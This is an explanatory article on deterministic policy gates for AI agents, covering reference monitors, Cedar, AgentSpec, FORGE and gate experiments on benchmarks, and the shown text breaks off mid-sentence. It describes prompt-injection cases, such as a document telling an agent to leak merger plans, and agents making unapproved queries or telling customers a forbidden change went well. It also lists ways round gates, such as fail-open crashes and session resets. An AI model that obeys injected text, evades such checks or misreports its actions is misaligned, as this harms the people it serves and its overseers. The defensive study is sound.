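# Deterministic Policy Gates for AI Agents: Rule Engines, Test Gates, Secret Scanners and Deployment Rules

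## What a deterministic gate is and where it sits

A deterministic policy gate is ordinary software that sits between an AI agent and the systems the agent can change. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop, proposing an action, receiving the result and proposing the next action. The action might be a refund, a shell command or an edit to a program. Before an action takes effect, the gate checks it against written rules and returns a verdict. No language model takes part in the verdict, and the same action under the same rules and circumstances always gets the same one.

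Gates go by many names, including permission rules, hooks, secret scanners, required checks and release conditions. Companies install them because their agents can edit code, run commands and change customers' orders, and a language model does not always follow its instructions. Computer security researchers worked out the main requirements for this kind of control in the early 1970s, when the untrusted party was a person who shared a military computer with others.

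### The agent loop

A language model on its own only produces text. It becomes an agent when ordinary software around it, called the harness, carries out the actions it proposes and returns the results. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt and sends it to the model, which returns either a final answer for the user or a request for a tool call. A tool call names a function, such as "shell", and gives its arguments, such as a command and the folder to run it in. The harness runs the function, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again, repeating this until the model returns a final answer.

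Anthropic documents the same cycle for Claude Code, its own coding agent, with a small worked example in which a user wants the failing tests in one file fixed. The model first calls for a test run, which shows three failures. It then reads two files, edits one of them and runs the tests again, and in its last turn it reports in plain text that they pass. The whole job takes five tool calls, and each of them is a point at which other software can step in. With a gate in place, one pass through the loop goes like this:

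1. The model writes a proposed action as a tool call.
2. The harness receives the call and holds it.
3. The gate examines the call and returns a verdict.
4. The harness runs the call, returns a refusal in place of a result, or waits for a person to answer.
5. The model receives the result or the refusal as new input and continues.

The run continues after a gate refuses a proposal. According to Anthropic, the model typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed. Some gates sit further from the model, on the server that stores a company's code or in the system that releases it. A proposal there also has no effect until other software acts on it.

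### The gate as a function

In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) define a gate as a function that takes a tool's name, the call's arguments and the current state of a database, and returns "allow" or "reject". They tested such gates on a simulated airline service desk, where the cancellation tool would cancel any existing reservation, even if the airline's policy did not permit it. One gate therefore looked up the fare, the timing, the insurance and any flights already flown, and rejected the cancellation if the reservation did not qualify, all without calling a model or writing to the database.

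Many products add a third verdict, which hands the decision to a person. The general form is then:

g(action, arguments, state) → {allow, deny, ask}

Claude Code has deny, ask and allow rules. The harness checks them in that order and applies the first one that matches, according to Anthropic's permissions documentation. An allow rule therefore cannot make an exception to a broader deny rule.

The state matters as much as the action. A call to cancel one reservation may be fine while the identical call for another breaks the policy. State can also include the history of the run. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, built a monitor named FORGE that records which messages and tool results could have influenced each action. An outgoing email is harmless if the agent has read only a public document. If the agent has read both a sensitive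 file and a document from an untrusted outsider, the same email may be a leak that the outsider planned. The name of the tool is no help in telling these cases apart, so the gate has to consult the record. (Rules of this sort need a language to express them, a matter for the section on policy engines.)

"Deterministic" means that the same proposed action, rules and recorded state always give the same verdict. This lets a developer test a new rule on a thousand past actions before switching it on, and lets an auditor replay a disputed decision and get the original verdict. An agent's results aren't guaranteed to repeat in this way. Reddy and colleagues saw results drift a little from run to run even with the model's randomness setting at zero.

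A deterministic gate can be consistently wrong. The same researchers compared every block their gates made with a reference solution to the task. The cancellation gate blocked 161 calls, all correctly. A gate on baggage changes blocked 42 calls, of which 2 were violations and 40 were changes that the reference solution also makes. Both gates were deterministic, but the baggage gate encoded the airline's policy badly and so repeated the same mistake.

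A correct rule can also give a wrong result if the recorded state is wrong. *Agenra (2026)*, a paper on a language for authorizing agents' tool calls, describes a compromised directory that supplies a false address. The monitor applies its lookup rule correctly, but the message still goes to the wrong place.

### Instructions and enforcement

The easiest way to give an agent a rule is to write it in the prompt. A sentence such as "never refund more than the customer paid" changes what the model is likely to propose, but a rule in the harness determines which actions take effect. Anthropic makes this distinction for Claude Code, where text in the prompt or in the project's file of standing instructions influences what the model tries to do but doesn't change what the harness permits.

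Palumbo and colleagues measured the difference on a drug-safety system in which several agents consult the US Food and Drug Administration's database of drug labels. Each agent had to get a supervisor's approval before its queries. Over 15 runs with instructions alone, agents built on the model GPT-4.1 made 40 unapproved queries. Over 15 runs with the monitor, they made none. The monitor blocked 40 attempts in those runs, so the agents were not following the instructions any better. After a refusal, they asked for approval and tried again. The system reached the right answer in all 15 runs, as it had without the monitor.

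GPT-4.1 is an old model, and a newer one might well follow the instruction more often, but that wouldn't guarantee that it follows it every time. The monitor's result held no matter how many times the agents tried, as long as every query passed through it.

A prompt can also describe a barrier that does not exist. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers evaluations in which the prompt stated that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

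Instructions are still useful. The Codex harness adds a message to the prompt describing the sandbox, which is the set of limits the operating system places on the files, network addresses and processes a program can reach. The message can save the agent from trying some actions that the operating system would block. Claude Code can go further by removing a forbidden tool's description from the model's context.

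### The reference monitor

The classic account of what such a mechanism needs is *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The main threat Anderson's panel considered was a malicious user with legitimate access who could write and run programs on the machine. Restricting access to the machine would not stop such a user, so the defence has to be in whatever controls the running programs.

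The panel's answer was the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of what that user may do. Anderson set three conditions for it:

- It must resist tampering, because a user who can alter the check can make it approve anything.
- The system must invoke it every time. If some group of programs may skip the check, then those programs are themselves part of the security machinery and have to meet the same standard.
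- It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing, since otherwise nobody can know that it works in all cases.

The third condition reflects Anderson's view that a successful attack shows a system is insecure, but a failed one shows very little. Anderson then applied the conditions to a commercial system of the day, a Honeywell computer running the GCOS III operating system. Its hardware acted as a kind of reference monitor by confining each user's program to its own area of memory. But the operating system suspended that check whenever it did work on a program's behalf, such as reading or writing data, so the check did not always apply. Treating the operating system itself as the monitor would not have met the third condition, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to analyse completely, and attackers had already broken into it in several exercises.

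An agent is much like Anderson's malicious user, even when nobody intends harm. It has legitimate access, it can run programs, and text it reads may steer it. Palumbo and colleagues therefore treat the agent as an untrusted component that might attempt anything, and assume nothing about its reasoning.

Tampering is a particular concern for coding agents because the rules file may be in the project the agent is editing. Claude Code saves some of its permission rules in a folder inside the project and gives that folder special protection, although one of its modes skips the prompts that guard it. *Agenra* requires protecting both the monitor and the path calls take to reach it.

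Gates vary greatly in size. Reddy and colleagues' gates are a few small Python functions, and *Agenra* has a core written in Lean, a language in which programs can carry mathematical proofs about their behaviour. The part of Claude Code that matches shell commands, by contrast, has lists of separators, wrappers and special cases. Anthropic warns that a rule on a command's text is not a security boundary around the program the command names.

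Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder published "The Protection of Information in Computer Systems" three years after Anderson. Its list of eight design principles still appears in university courses, and Levchenko (2017) reproduces it for one such course in *Principles*. Of the eight, complete mediation, least privilege and fail-safe defaults apply most directly to agents. *NOMOS (2026)*, a paper on gates for tool calls, presents its design as a restatement of principles from this period.

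Complete mediation is a stricter form of Anderson's second condition. It requires a check on every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. Saltzer and Schroeder were also wary of systems that save time by reusing an earlier decision, since the authority behind it may have changed. The same concern applies when a person clicks "yes, and don't ask again" in a coding agent and the harness applies that answer in later sessions.

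Least privilege means that each program and user should hold only the permissions needed for the job. It limits the damage when something goes wrong, including when a gate allows an action it should have blocked. An agent that has no password for the live payment database cannot corrupt it, even if a badly written rule lets the attempt through.

The principle of fail-safe defaults, which Saltzer and Schroeder credit to E. Glaser, is to start from no access and list what is permitted. They favor this approach because it makes mistakes easier to notice. If someone leaves a legitimate action off the list, the system refuses it, a user complains and the fault gets fixed. With a list of forbidden actions, an omission lets the system allow something it should refuse, and nobody may notice in normal use.

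### When the gate itself breaks

A gate's default applies to actions that no rule mentions. A separate design choice determines what happens when the gate crashes, times out or cannot interpret its input. In those cases, a fail-closed gate blocks the action and a fail-open gate allows it.

The airline gates of Reddy and colleagues fail open. If a gate raises an error, the harness records it and runs the original call, because the researchers did not want faults in their code to stop legitimate work. That is reasonable in a simulation, where the worst outcome is a lower score. It would be a poor choice for a gate on real payments, since anyone who found an input that crashed the gate could use it to bypass the gate. But a gate that fails closed stops all the work that depends on it when it goes down, and people under pressure may switch it off altogether.

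A gate can also ask a person for approval instead of allowing or blocking an action itself. Claude Code does this when it cannot fully parse a shell command or when a command is longer than 10,000 characters. This works only if someone is there to answer and reads the command.

### How gates go wrong

A false block occurs when a gate refuses an action it should have allowed, as with the 40 wrongly refused baggage changes. Reddy and colleagues found another case in a simulated shop, where a coding error made a gate block corrected second attempts that the shop's own tool would have accepted. False blocks are annoying but visible, because the refusal appears in the log and the agent gets stuck or tries another approach.

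The opposite mistake is a missed violation, where the gate allows a forbidden or harmful action. The usual cause is a gap in the rules. Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge this limit on their own guarantee, noting that the monitor will permit an unsafe action if the policy permits it. The log then shows an ordinary approval, so someone has to compare the outcome with what should have happened to find the error.

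The remaining possibility is that the action never reached the gate. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox covers only the shell tool that comes with Codex. Third-party tools connected through the Model Context Protocol must enforce their own limits. FORGE likewise covers only the channels its makers have connected to it, so it does not check a program that opens a network connection some other way. Better rules do not help if the gate never checks the action. The remedy is to connect the missing channel to the gate or close it, for instance by removing the network access or password that made it usable.

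These differences affect how far an operator can trust a gate's statistics. Precision is the share of a gate's blocks that are correct, and an operator can estimate it by reviewing the log of refusals. For the baggage gate it was 5%. Recall is the share of true violations that the gate catches. An operator can't estimate it from the refusals alone, because the violations the gate missed are among the approvals. Actions that bypassed the gate are in neither list, so a gate's record can show no errors even when violations are bypassing it.

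### The route of one change

Suppose an online shop's payment service sometimes charges a customer twice. The customer presses "pay", the confirmation gets lost, the shop's software retries, and the payment service treats the retry as a new purchase. An engineer asks a coding agent to fix the bug. A sensible fix is to give each purchase a unique label and ignore a second charge with the same label.

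The agent begins by reading the code and running programs. The harness checks each command against its rules, which might let the agent read a file without approval but require the engineer's approval before it deletes a folder. At a lower level, a sandbox blocks the agent's programs from reaching the live payment network, however the agent words its commands.

When the edits are ready, the agent saves them as a commit, a recorded set of changes to the code. A secret scanner searches the commit for passwords, keys and access tokens. If the agent has copied a live payment key into a test file, the scanner can block the commit or stop the agent from pushing it (uploading it to the company's shared code store). Palumbo and colleagues set up a gate of this kind for a coding agent. Their monitor blocked each push until a secret scan and an automatic search for programming faults had covered every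 recent edit.

Next the agent opens a pull request, a proposal to add its commits to the main version of the code. This triggers continuous integration (CI), the automated building and testing of each proposed change. A test gate blocks the pull request until specified tests pass. One test might send the same purchase twice and check that the customer pays only once. The company may keep some tests where the agent cannot see or edit them, so that it cannot tailor its fix to them.

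Merging the pull request adds its changes to the main version of the code. A merge rule might require that all the tests have passed and that an engineer responsible for the payment code has approved the change.

The merged code doesn't affect customers until deployment puts it on the running systems. A deployment rule might send only one purchase in a hundred through the new code for the first hour and halt the release if duplicate charges or failed payments exceed a set level.

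The shop still owes money to the customers who paid twice. A second agent, which handles customer service, proposes each refund as a tool call with an order number and an amount. Before any money moves, a policy engine, software that checks proposed actions against written rules, looks up the order. It allows the refund if the records show two charges, the amount matches the second one and nobody has already refunded it. If the refund is above a certain sum, the engine sends it to a person for approval.

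## Policy engines that check each tool call

A shop could write its refund limits into the refund tool as a few lines of code. That works for one tool and one limit, but a company with dozens of tools ends up with rules scattered across dozens of programs, and an auditor who wants to know who can issue refunds has to read them all. Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024) add in *Cedar* that such checks are easy to get wrong, since dropping a single "not" can reverse a permission.

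A policy engine keeps the rules in one place, outside both the agent and its tools. Amazon Web Services (AWS) developed Cedar, a language for writing these rules, and uses it in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a platform for running agents. The platform's policy engine left its trial phase in March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026).

### One call from start to finish

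AWS's *Policy Overview* follows a $450 refund request through the engine. The agent can reach the refund tool only through a gateway, a server between the agent and the tools. The gateway holds the call until the engine decides whether to allow it.

The gateway first turns the call into a request with four parts. The principal is the user the agent is acting for, the action is the tool's name, and the resource is the gateway itself. The context holds the call's arguments, here an order number and the amount. The user's login token, a signed record from the company's login system, also supplies facts such as a username and a role.

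A rule's reliability depends partly on where its facts come from. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* explains that the model cannot alter the login token's contents but writes the tool call's arguments itself. A rule can still safely compare the refund amount with a limit, because the tool will pay out that same amount. But a rule that relied on an argument such as "customer is a premium member" would let the model grant itself permission.

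The engine also has access to few facts. An ordinary rule can use the caller's identity and the tool's arguments, according to AWS's *Schema constraints*, and the current time, according to AWS's *Policy authoring guide*. It can't look up an order in the shop's database. To check that a customer paid twice, the shop would have to put the lookup in the refund tool or use a rule that can read the results of earlier calls.

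Next, the engine compares the request with its rules. In AWS's example, one rule permits a user named "refund-agent" to call the refund tool if the amount is below $500. The $450 refund matches this rule and no other rule forbids it, so the gateway passes the call to the tool. No rule would permit a $600 refund, so the gateway would refuse it.

FORGE, the monitor that Palumbo and colleagues built, returns a trace of the facts and rules behind each denial so that the agent doesn't have to guess what went wrong.

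The last step is to log the decision. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* describes how AgentCore also uses its logs for trial runs. The engine evaluates a trial rule against live traffic without enforcing it and counts the decisions the rule would have changed. If a new prohibition would have blocked 200 refunds last week, someone can review those cases before the rule affects any customer. A separate switch puts the whole engine into log-only mode, in which the gateway doesn't block any calls, even those that break fully active rules. Rule changes take a few seconds to reach the engine, so even an emergency prohibition doesn't apply immediately.

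### How Cedar resolves conflicts

Two rules can disagree about the same call. Cedar has two kinds of rule, "permit" and "forbid", and AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives the procedure for combining them. If P is the set of permit rules and F the set of forbid rules, then for a request r:

allow(r) ⇔ (some p in P matches r) and (no f in F matches r)

The first half of the formula makes denial the default, as Saltzer and Schroeder recommended. An engine with no rules denies everything, and the agent can't use a newly connected tool until someone writes a permit rule for it.

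A forbid rule always overrides a permit rule. If a security team forbids refunds on orders more than 90 days old, no permit rule that another team adds later can allow them. This also makes changes easier to review, because a new forbid rule can never grant access and a new permit rule can never remove it, so a reviewer has only one kind of mistake to look for in each. The drawback is that any exception to a forbid rule has to be written into the rule itself, in an "unless" clause, and some permit rule must still match the request.

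The order of rules in Cedar doesn't affect the result, so several teams can add rules in any sequence. In a system that applies the first matching rule, moving a line can change who has access. Cedar's engine can also skip rules that could not apply to the request, which made decisions 10 to 18 times faster on average in tests by Cutler and colleagues.

Cedar rules have no general loops and no side effects, so every evaluation ends, and a rule cannot contact a website or change a value that another rule reads. These limits also keep evaluations fast. In tests by Cutler and colleagues on three sample applications, Cedar was about 29 to 35 times faster than OpenFGA and 43 to 81 times faster than Rego, two other open-source policy languages. Most of these researchers worked at AWS, which developed Cedar, so the comparison was not independent.

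They also wrote a mathematical model of Cedar in Lean and proved that it has these properties. The engine that customers run is a separate program written in Rust. To check that it behaves like the model, the team runs both on large numbers of random inputs and compares the answers.

### Finding mistakes before the rules run

Because Cedar is so restricted, software can translate a set of rules into logical formulas and answer questions about every possible request, whereas a test suite covers only the requests someone thought of. In the sample applications, answering a question took 75 milliseconds on average.

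In an AWS example, one rule permits refunds below $100 for gold customers, and another forbids refunds below $500 for gold and platinum customers. Together, they prevent every gold customer from getting a refund. The analysis detects this conflict when someone tries to attach the rules to a gateway, and the operation fails with an explanation.

The analysis can also compare an old version of the rules with a new one. Suppose a rule permits bulk discounts on orders of at least 50 items, except for limited-edition products. An engineer adds a condition to the exception, so that it covers only limited-edition orders of more than 200 items. An order for 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount, even though adding a condition seems to tighten the rule. The analysis reports that the new version is more permissive.

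Cutler and colleagues give a similar example from a to-do list application, in which someone merges two rules to tidy them. The software finds a request that the original rules allow and the merged rule denies, from an intern asking for a list of their own to-do lists.

These checks only compare rules with each other, so they can't detect a rule that differs from what the company wanted. If someone types a refund limit of $5,000 instead of $500, the rules may be consistent and still allow refunds ten times too large.

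### AgentSpec: trigger, check and enforce

Cedar's verdict is either allow or deny. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AGENTSPEC*, describe a rule language with a wider choice of responses. Each rule names an event that activates it, the conditions to check and the response to enforce. Their example covers a user who asks an agent to send $100 to Bob. Bob is the user's son, but the agent might one day pick a different Bob:

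```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not". Just before any transfer, the software checks whether the recipient is a verified family member. If so, the money goes through. Otherwise, the agent pauses and the user decides. A programmer has to write the function `is_to_family_member`, and the rule is only as reliable as that function and the list of relatives it uses.

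A rule can also stop the agent, run a predefined action or tell the language model to re-examine its plan. In the last case, the model decides what to do next, so the outcome is no longer deterministic.

AgentSpec intervenes only when a rule matches, whereas Cedar denies any action that no policy permits. If someone writing the rules forgets a case, the result is a missed violation in AgentSpec and a false block in Cedar.

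Wang and colleagues first tested rules they had written by hand. For a coding agent, they used 750 risky instructions in 25 categories, such as posting sensitive files online. The agent tried to run 422 programs in response, and the rules flagged 333, or 79%. The paper's headline figure of "over 90%" fits these counts if one excludes two categories in which the agent's code lacked the flaw the instruction had asked for. The rules did badly on one category, side-channel vulnerabilities, flagging 3 of 25 programs.

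The researchers then examined the 333 flagged programs and let 58 proceed as harmless, so about one flag in six was a false alarm. Because the rules referred flagged programs to a person instead of blocking them outright, each false alarm caused an interruption.

The household-robot agent received hazardous tasks such as filling a mug with water and pouring it onto a laptop. Without rules, it completed 79% of the tasks that involved breaking or dropping things, the highest rate for any hazard category. With the rules, it completed no hazardous tasks in any category, and its success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. One rule covered 96 of the hazards by letting the robot pour liquid only onto items listed as safe to get wet, such as houseplants.

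For self-driving cars, the team used eight scenarios in which a car had broken a traffic law, caused a collision or failed to finish its journey. With the rules in place, every run complied. But the perfect score is weak evidence of how the rules would handle new situations, because there were so few scenarios and the rules came from an earlier project on repairing the same kinds of failure.

The rules added only a few milliseconds, compared with average task times of 25 seconds for the coding agent and 10 seconds for the robot.

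Wang and colleagues also had OpenAI's o1, a leading model at the time, write the rules. For the coding and robot agents, they gave o1 a tenth of the risky cases as examples and tested its rules on the rest. The rules caught 87.26% of the risky code. For the robot, the paper reports a precision of 95.56% and a recall of 70.96%. On the usual definitions, about one block in 22 was wrong and 29% of the hazards got through. However, the paper also gives 95.56% as the share of risky cases the rules caught, which would be the recall, so the robot figures are hard to interpret. For the cars, o1 had no example scenarios, and its rules prevented the violation in five of the eight scenarios.

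The mistakes are more informative than the percentages. Some of o1's rules protected only the files named in its examples and missed similar ones. Given the vague guideline not to pour liquids in ways that cause harm, it banned pouring altogether, including onto houseplants. One of its driving rules applied a speed limit for fog and rain in the fast lane only. Newer models would probably make fewer of these errors. (Who should write and approve rules is a question for a later section.)

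### Rules about what influenced an action

Some decisions depend on what happened earlier in the run, as with the outgoing email that may or may not be a leak. Palumbo and colleagues write rules for such cases in Datalog, a language from database research. A Datalog program consists of facts and of rules that derive further facts from them. Two rules are enough to track the influence of untrusted text:

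```
Tainted(x) :- Untrusted(x).
Tainted(x) :- DependsOn(x, y), Tainted(y).
```

The symbol `:-` means "if" and a comma means "and". The first rule taints anything from an untrusted source. The second taints any event that depends on a tainted event. Because the second rule refers to its own conclusion, it can follow a chain of any length. For example, if a hostile document influences a summary, the summary influences a message to a second agent, and that agent drafts an email, the email is tainted too.

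A similar pair of rules tracks secrets. A final rule denies any action that is tainted, carries a secret and sends something outside the company.

The engine reaches a verdict by applying the rules repeatedly until they produce no new conclusions. With a finite number of facts, this process always ends and always reaches the same conclusions. Rules can also use "not", for example to deny a database query that has not been approved. The language forbids circular uses of "not", because a rule such as "deny this if it is not denied" has no consistent answer.

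Datalog treats any fact it cannot derive as false, so an incomplete record can cause a false block or a missed violation, depending on the rule. If an approval is missing from the record, the engine denies the query, so the rule fails closed. If the record omits the fact that a document came from an outsider, the engine allows an email it should have blocked.

FORGE builds the record as the agents run. It stores every message, tool call and tool result as a point in a graph and draws an arrow from each one to any later event that may have used it. When an agent proposes an action, FORGE finds the message that requested it and waits until the engine has received everything that leads up to that message. It then adds facts about the action and the user's verified identity, and evaluates the rules. A denial overrides a permission, as in Cedar. If the rules produce neither, FORGE applies the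 operator's default.

The monitor can't determine which parts of a language model's input affected an output, so it treats each output as depending on every message the model received. After an agent reads one hostile document, all its later messages in that conversation count as tainted, even if it ignored the document. This avoids missing a leak but can block harmless work.

Palumbo and colleagues guarantee that FORGE will enforce its policy if every relevant action passes through the monitor and the recorded facts are accurate. They note that the second condition can fail when a tool starts several tasks at once and one of them sends a message before FORGE has recorded it. The engine may then base its decision on an incomplete graph. The remedy is to connect the monitor to those inner tasks as well.

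### What the provenance rules achieved

In the first experiment, an agent with access to classified files and an email tool had to summarize an outside document containing hidden instructions to send top-secret merger plans to an attacker. With only a prompt telling it not to leak data, an agent built on GPT-4.1-mini sent the plans in all five trials. Palumbo and colleagues then tried three versions of the rules. Two used the military principle that users may read only up to their own clearance and send only to people with the same clearance or higher. The third tracked taint and secrets as described above. None allowed a leak in five trials, and the agent still sent a legitimate summary every time. The average time per task rose from 5.3 seconds to between 7.6 and 11.1 seconds.

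A second experiment used simulated customer service, with 50 airline tasks and 114 retail tasks. Three models attempted each task four times with the monitor and four times without. Average success rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on the airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on the retail ones. Nearly all of the airline gain came from tasks in which the monitor had blocked something. The benefit was uneven, though. GPT-5.2 gained 14.5 points on the airline tasks, while Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 1.5. (The next section looks at how blocking an action can help an agent finish its task.)

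In the drug-safety system, enforcement modestly increased the average time per question, from 59.4 to 67.3 seconds, mainly because agents had to repeat the queries that the monitor blocked.

The largest test used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does banking, travel and office tasks while tool results contain hostile text meant to redirect it. Palumbo and colleagues ran 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacks, five times each, with an agent built on GPT-4o. They compared two policies in FORGE. The information-flow policy blocks any consequential action once untrusted text is in the agent's context. The provenance policy checks whether the user asked for each action and whether details such as the recipient came from an acceptable source. A third defence, the tool filter, has a language model choose in advance which tools the task needs. In all the results below, the harness also repeated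 the user's request after each batch of tool results.

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated request only | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% |
| Tool filter | 73.4% | 69.5% | 3.1% |
| Information-flow policy | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.6% |
| Provenance policy | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.9% |

Both policies stopped nearly all the attacks. The benchmark counts some attempts as successes even when FORGE blocked them. Excluding those, the attack success rate falls to 0.3% for the information-flow policy and 0.2% for the provenance policy. The remaining successes were in the agent's final written answer, which the monitor did not check.

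The provenance policy preserved far more work than the information-flow policy, but it still stopped the agent from finishing about a quarter of the ordinary tasks it would otherwise have completed. The tool filter halved that loss but let through more than three times as many attacks. Which of the two is better depends on how much harm a successful attack would do. The attacks all followed one pattern, so the figures don't show how the defences would rank against other kinds.

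The engine itself added negligible delay. In the airline tests with 32 agents running at once, a typical decision took less than a millisecond.

### Limits that add up

A rule that checks each call separately cannot limit the total across calls. If a shop permits refunds of up to $100, an agent can issue ten refunds of $90 and pay out $900 without breaking the rule. This can happen without bad intent, for example if the agent is stuck in a loop or ten customers have genuine complaints.

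The remedy is to add a running total to the state. If the refunds so far are a₁ to aₙ₋₁ and the shop sets a limit of $300 a day, the condition for the next refund becomes:

aₙ ≤ 100 and (a₁ + … + aₙ₋₁) + aₙ ≤ 300

The first three refunds of $90 bring the total to $270. The fourth would bring it to $360, so the engine denies it.

Plain Cedar cannot express this, because it evaluates only the current request. In the summer of 2026, AWS released Dogwood, an extension of Cedar whose rules can consult earlier calls (InfoQ, *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls*, 2026). A Dogwood rule can count past calls, add up their amounts, or compare a call with an earlier result. One example in AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* permits a transfer only to an account that the agent has looked up within the past hour, so the agent cannot pay an account number it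 has made up. FORGE can also enforce limits over time, but Datalog has no built-in support for time, so the policy author has to handle the timestamps by hand.

Agents often send several calls at once, and a rule that limits a total can miss the calls still in progress. InfoQ describes a $5,000 limit and three $2,000 transfers that arrive together. If the rule adds up completed transfers, it finds a total of zero each time and allows all three, for $6,000. Changing one word makes the rule add up requests instead, so it counts each transfer as soon as it arrives and denies the third.

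If the engine counts requests, a refund that it allows but the payment system rejects still uses up part of the limit. The engine may then wrongly block a later refund.

Privy, whose service signs cryptocurrency transactions, updates its totals only after signing and acknowledges that simultaneous requests may all pass. It describes its caps as a way to prevent disasters and advises customers to limit each transaction as well. Together, the two limits bound the loss. If at most k refunds of up to $100 can be in progress at once, the total can exceed its limit by no more than (k − 1) × $100. With three at a time, the shop's $300 limit could let through at most $500.

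AgentCore's policy engine can decide on stale data because AgentCore records a result shortly after the call finishes. If an agent gets an approval and immediately sends the transfer, the engine may not have a record of the approval yet. AWS's *Temporal policies* advises developers to wait for the first result before sending a call that depends on it. FORGE makes the monitor wait instead, which delays the decision slightly but doesn't rely on the developer.

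A delay can also cause a missed violation. One of AWS's example rules limits each approval to a single transfer by checking that no transfer has finished since the approval. Two transfers sent together could both pass because neither has finished. The payment tool can prevent this by marking the approval as used in the same database operation that moves the money.

AgentCore keeps a separate history for each session, a group of calls with the same session number. The caller chooses that number, and a new number resets the running total to zero, so AWS warns that a limit on the total is not a security control against a determined caller. The company's own application should set the number, and the agent should not be able to change it. AWS's *Policy sessions and identity propagation* recommends a new session for each conversation in most cases, but a customer who starts three conversations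 then gets the full limit three times. Using one long-running session per user avoids this, but unrelated tasks then share a single limit.

A time window can be no longer than 24 hours, so the engine can't enforce a monthly limit. Limiting refunds to all customers combined is also difficult, because the engine keeps each user's history separate. The shop's payment database is a better place to enforce both limits, because it records every refund, whichever agent or employee issued it.

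When someone adds or changes a history-based rule, AWS ends all open sessions that use the engine, because their records no longer match the rules. New sessions start with an empty history, so if an engineer lowers the refund limit at noon, the total no longer includes that morning's refunds.

A running total makes decisions harder to check because the same $90 refund may get different verdicts in the morning and the afternoon. An auditor therefore needs the full history to reproduce a decision. The company has to protect that history from tampering, keep accurate timestamps and decide how long to store what may be sensitive data. Decisions can also take longer as the history grows.

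The automated analysis that found the conflict between the two gold-customer rules also doesn't work on a set of rules that uses history. AWS made Dogwood a separate language so that companies whose rules don't need history can keep using plain Cedar and its analysis.

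## What gates do to violations and to task success

The agents that Palumbo and colleagues tested finished more airline tasks with the monitor than without it, even though a gate can only take options away and so might be expected to reduce completed work as well as rule violations. Reddy and colleagues found a larger gain with much simpler gates, and worked out where it came from.

### Permissive tools and silent failures

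The main experiment uses the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service. One language model acts as the agent and another plays the customer. The agent has a written company policy and tools for reading and changing a database. The benchmark scores each attempt by the database's final state.

The airline tools carry out any well-formed request, even one the policy forbids. When the agent cancels a booking against the policy, the cancellation tool returns no error, and the agent may tell the customer that everything went well. In 78% of the failures with a small model, the database ended up wrong but no tool had reported a problem.

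A self-enforcing tool checks each request against the policy before acting on it. The benchmark's retail tool, for example, cancels an order only if the order is still pending and the reason is valid. A forbidden request returns an error and changes nothing, so the agent finds out while it can still try something else.

Blocking an action can help an agent finish its task. If a permissive tool carries out a forbidden change, the database is wrong and the agent has no sign that it needs to repair anything. A gate stops the change and gives the agent the error message the tool should have given.

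Some silent failures violate no policy. An agent that picks the wrong flight or forgets a step leaves the database wrong without raising an error, and a gate that checks only the policy would let the mistake through.

### The airline experiment

Reddy and colleagues put four gates, all of which fail open, in front of the tools that change the database:

- The cancellation gate blocks cancellations that the airline's policy forbids.
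- The baggage gate blocks changes that charge the wrong price for bags or remove bags against the policy.
- The passenger gate blocks any change to the number of passengers on a booking.
- The read-first gate blocks changes to a record that the agent has not read in the current session.

The agent ran on gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and attempted each of the 50 tasks five times. It succeeded in 74 of 250 attempts (29.6%) without gates and 105 (42.0%) with them. The 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from 4.0 to 21.2 points, so it is fairly clear that gates helped, but uncertain by how much. When the experiment was repeated with new random seeds and 15 attempts per task, the success rate was 30.8% without gates and 43.1% with them.

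The repeat makes it unlikely that luck in individual runs explains the result. However, it used the same 50 tasks, and the researchers acknowledge that a trial on tasks new to the gates would be a better test.

The agent also became more consistent with gates, solving 13 of the 50 tasks on all five attempts, up from 4 without them. Consistency matters to a company because a real customer's request usually gets one attempt, and nobody has a reason to retry after a silent failure.

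A better prompt would not always replace a gate, as one task shows. In it, a customer lies about when they made a booking to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. An agent that knows the rule perfectly can still break it by believing the customer. The cancellation gate takes the booking time from the database instead. Agents with gates solved this task in all 16 attempts, across two models and several settings, while agents without gates solved it at most once in 16.

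With the same gates, the success rate of gpt-5.2, a much stronger model but an old one by late 2026, rose from 61.2% to 71.6%. This result is only suggestive, because nobody has replicated it and the confidence interval for the gain starts at 0.4 points. gpt-5.2 still attempted forbidden changes, and the gates blocked something in 43 of its 250 attempts, compared with 83 for gpt-4o-mini.

### Where the gain came from

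If gates cause the improvement, it should appear mainly in tasks where they block something. With gpt-4o-mini, at least one gate did so in 26 of the 50 tasks. Success on those tasks rose by 19.2 points, from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other 24 it rose by 5.0 points. Weighting each gain by its share of the tasks gives the overall figure:

0.52 × 19.2 + 0.48 × 5.0 ≈ 10.0 + 2.4 = 12.4 points

The 2.4 points are probably chance, because a gate that never blocks anything cannot change the outcome, and the confidence interval for those 24 tasks includes zero. About 10 points of the gain come from tasks in which the gates blocked something, though chance may have raised or lowered that figure too.

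The same sum for gpt-5.2 has a different balance. Only 18 tasks involved a block, but success on them doubled, from 33.3% to 66.7%, while the other 32 tasks lost 2.5 points:

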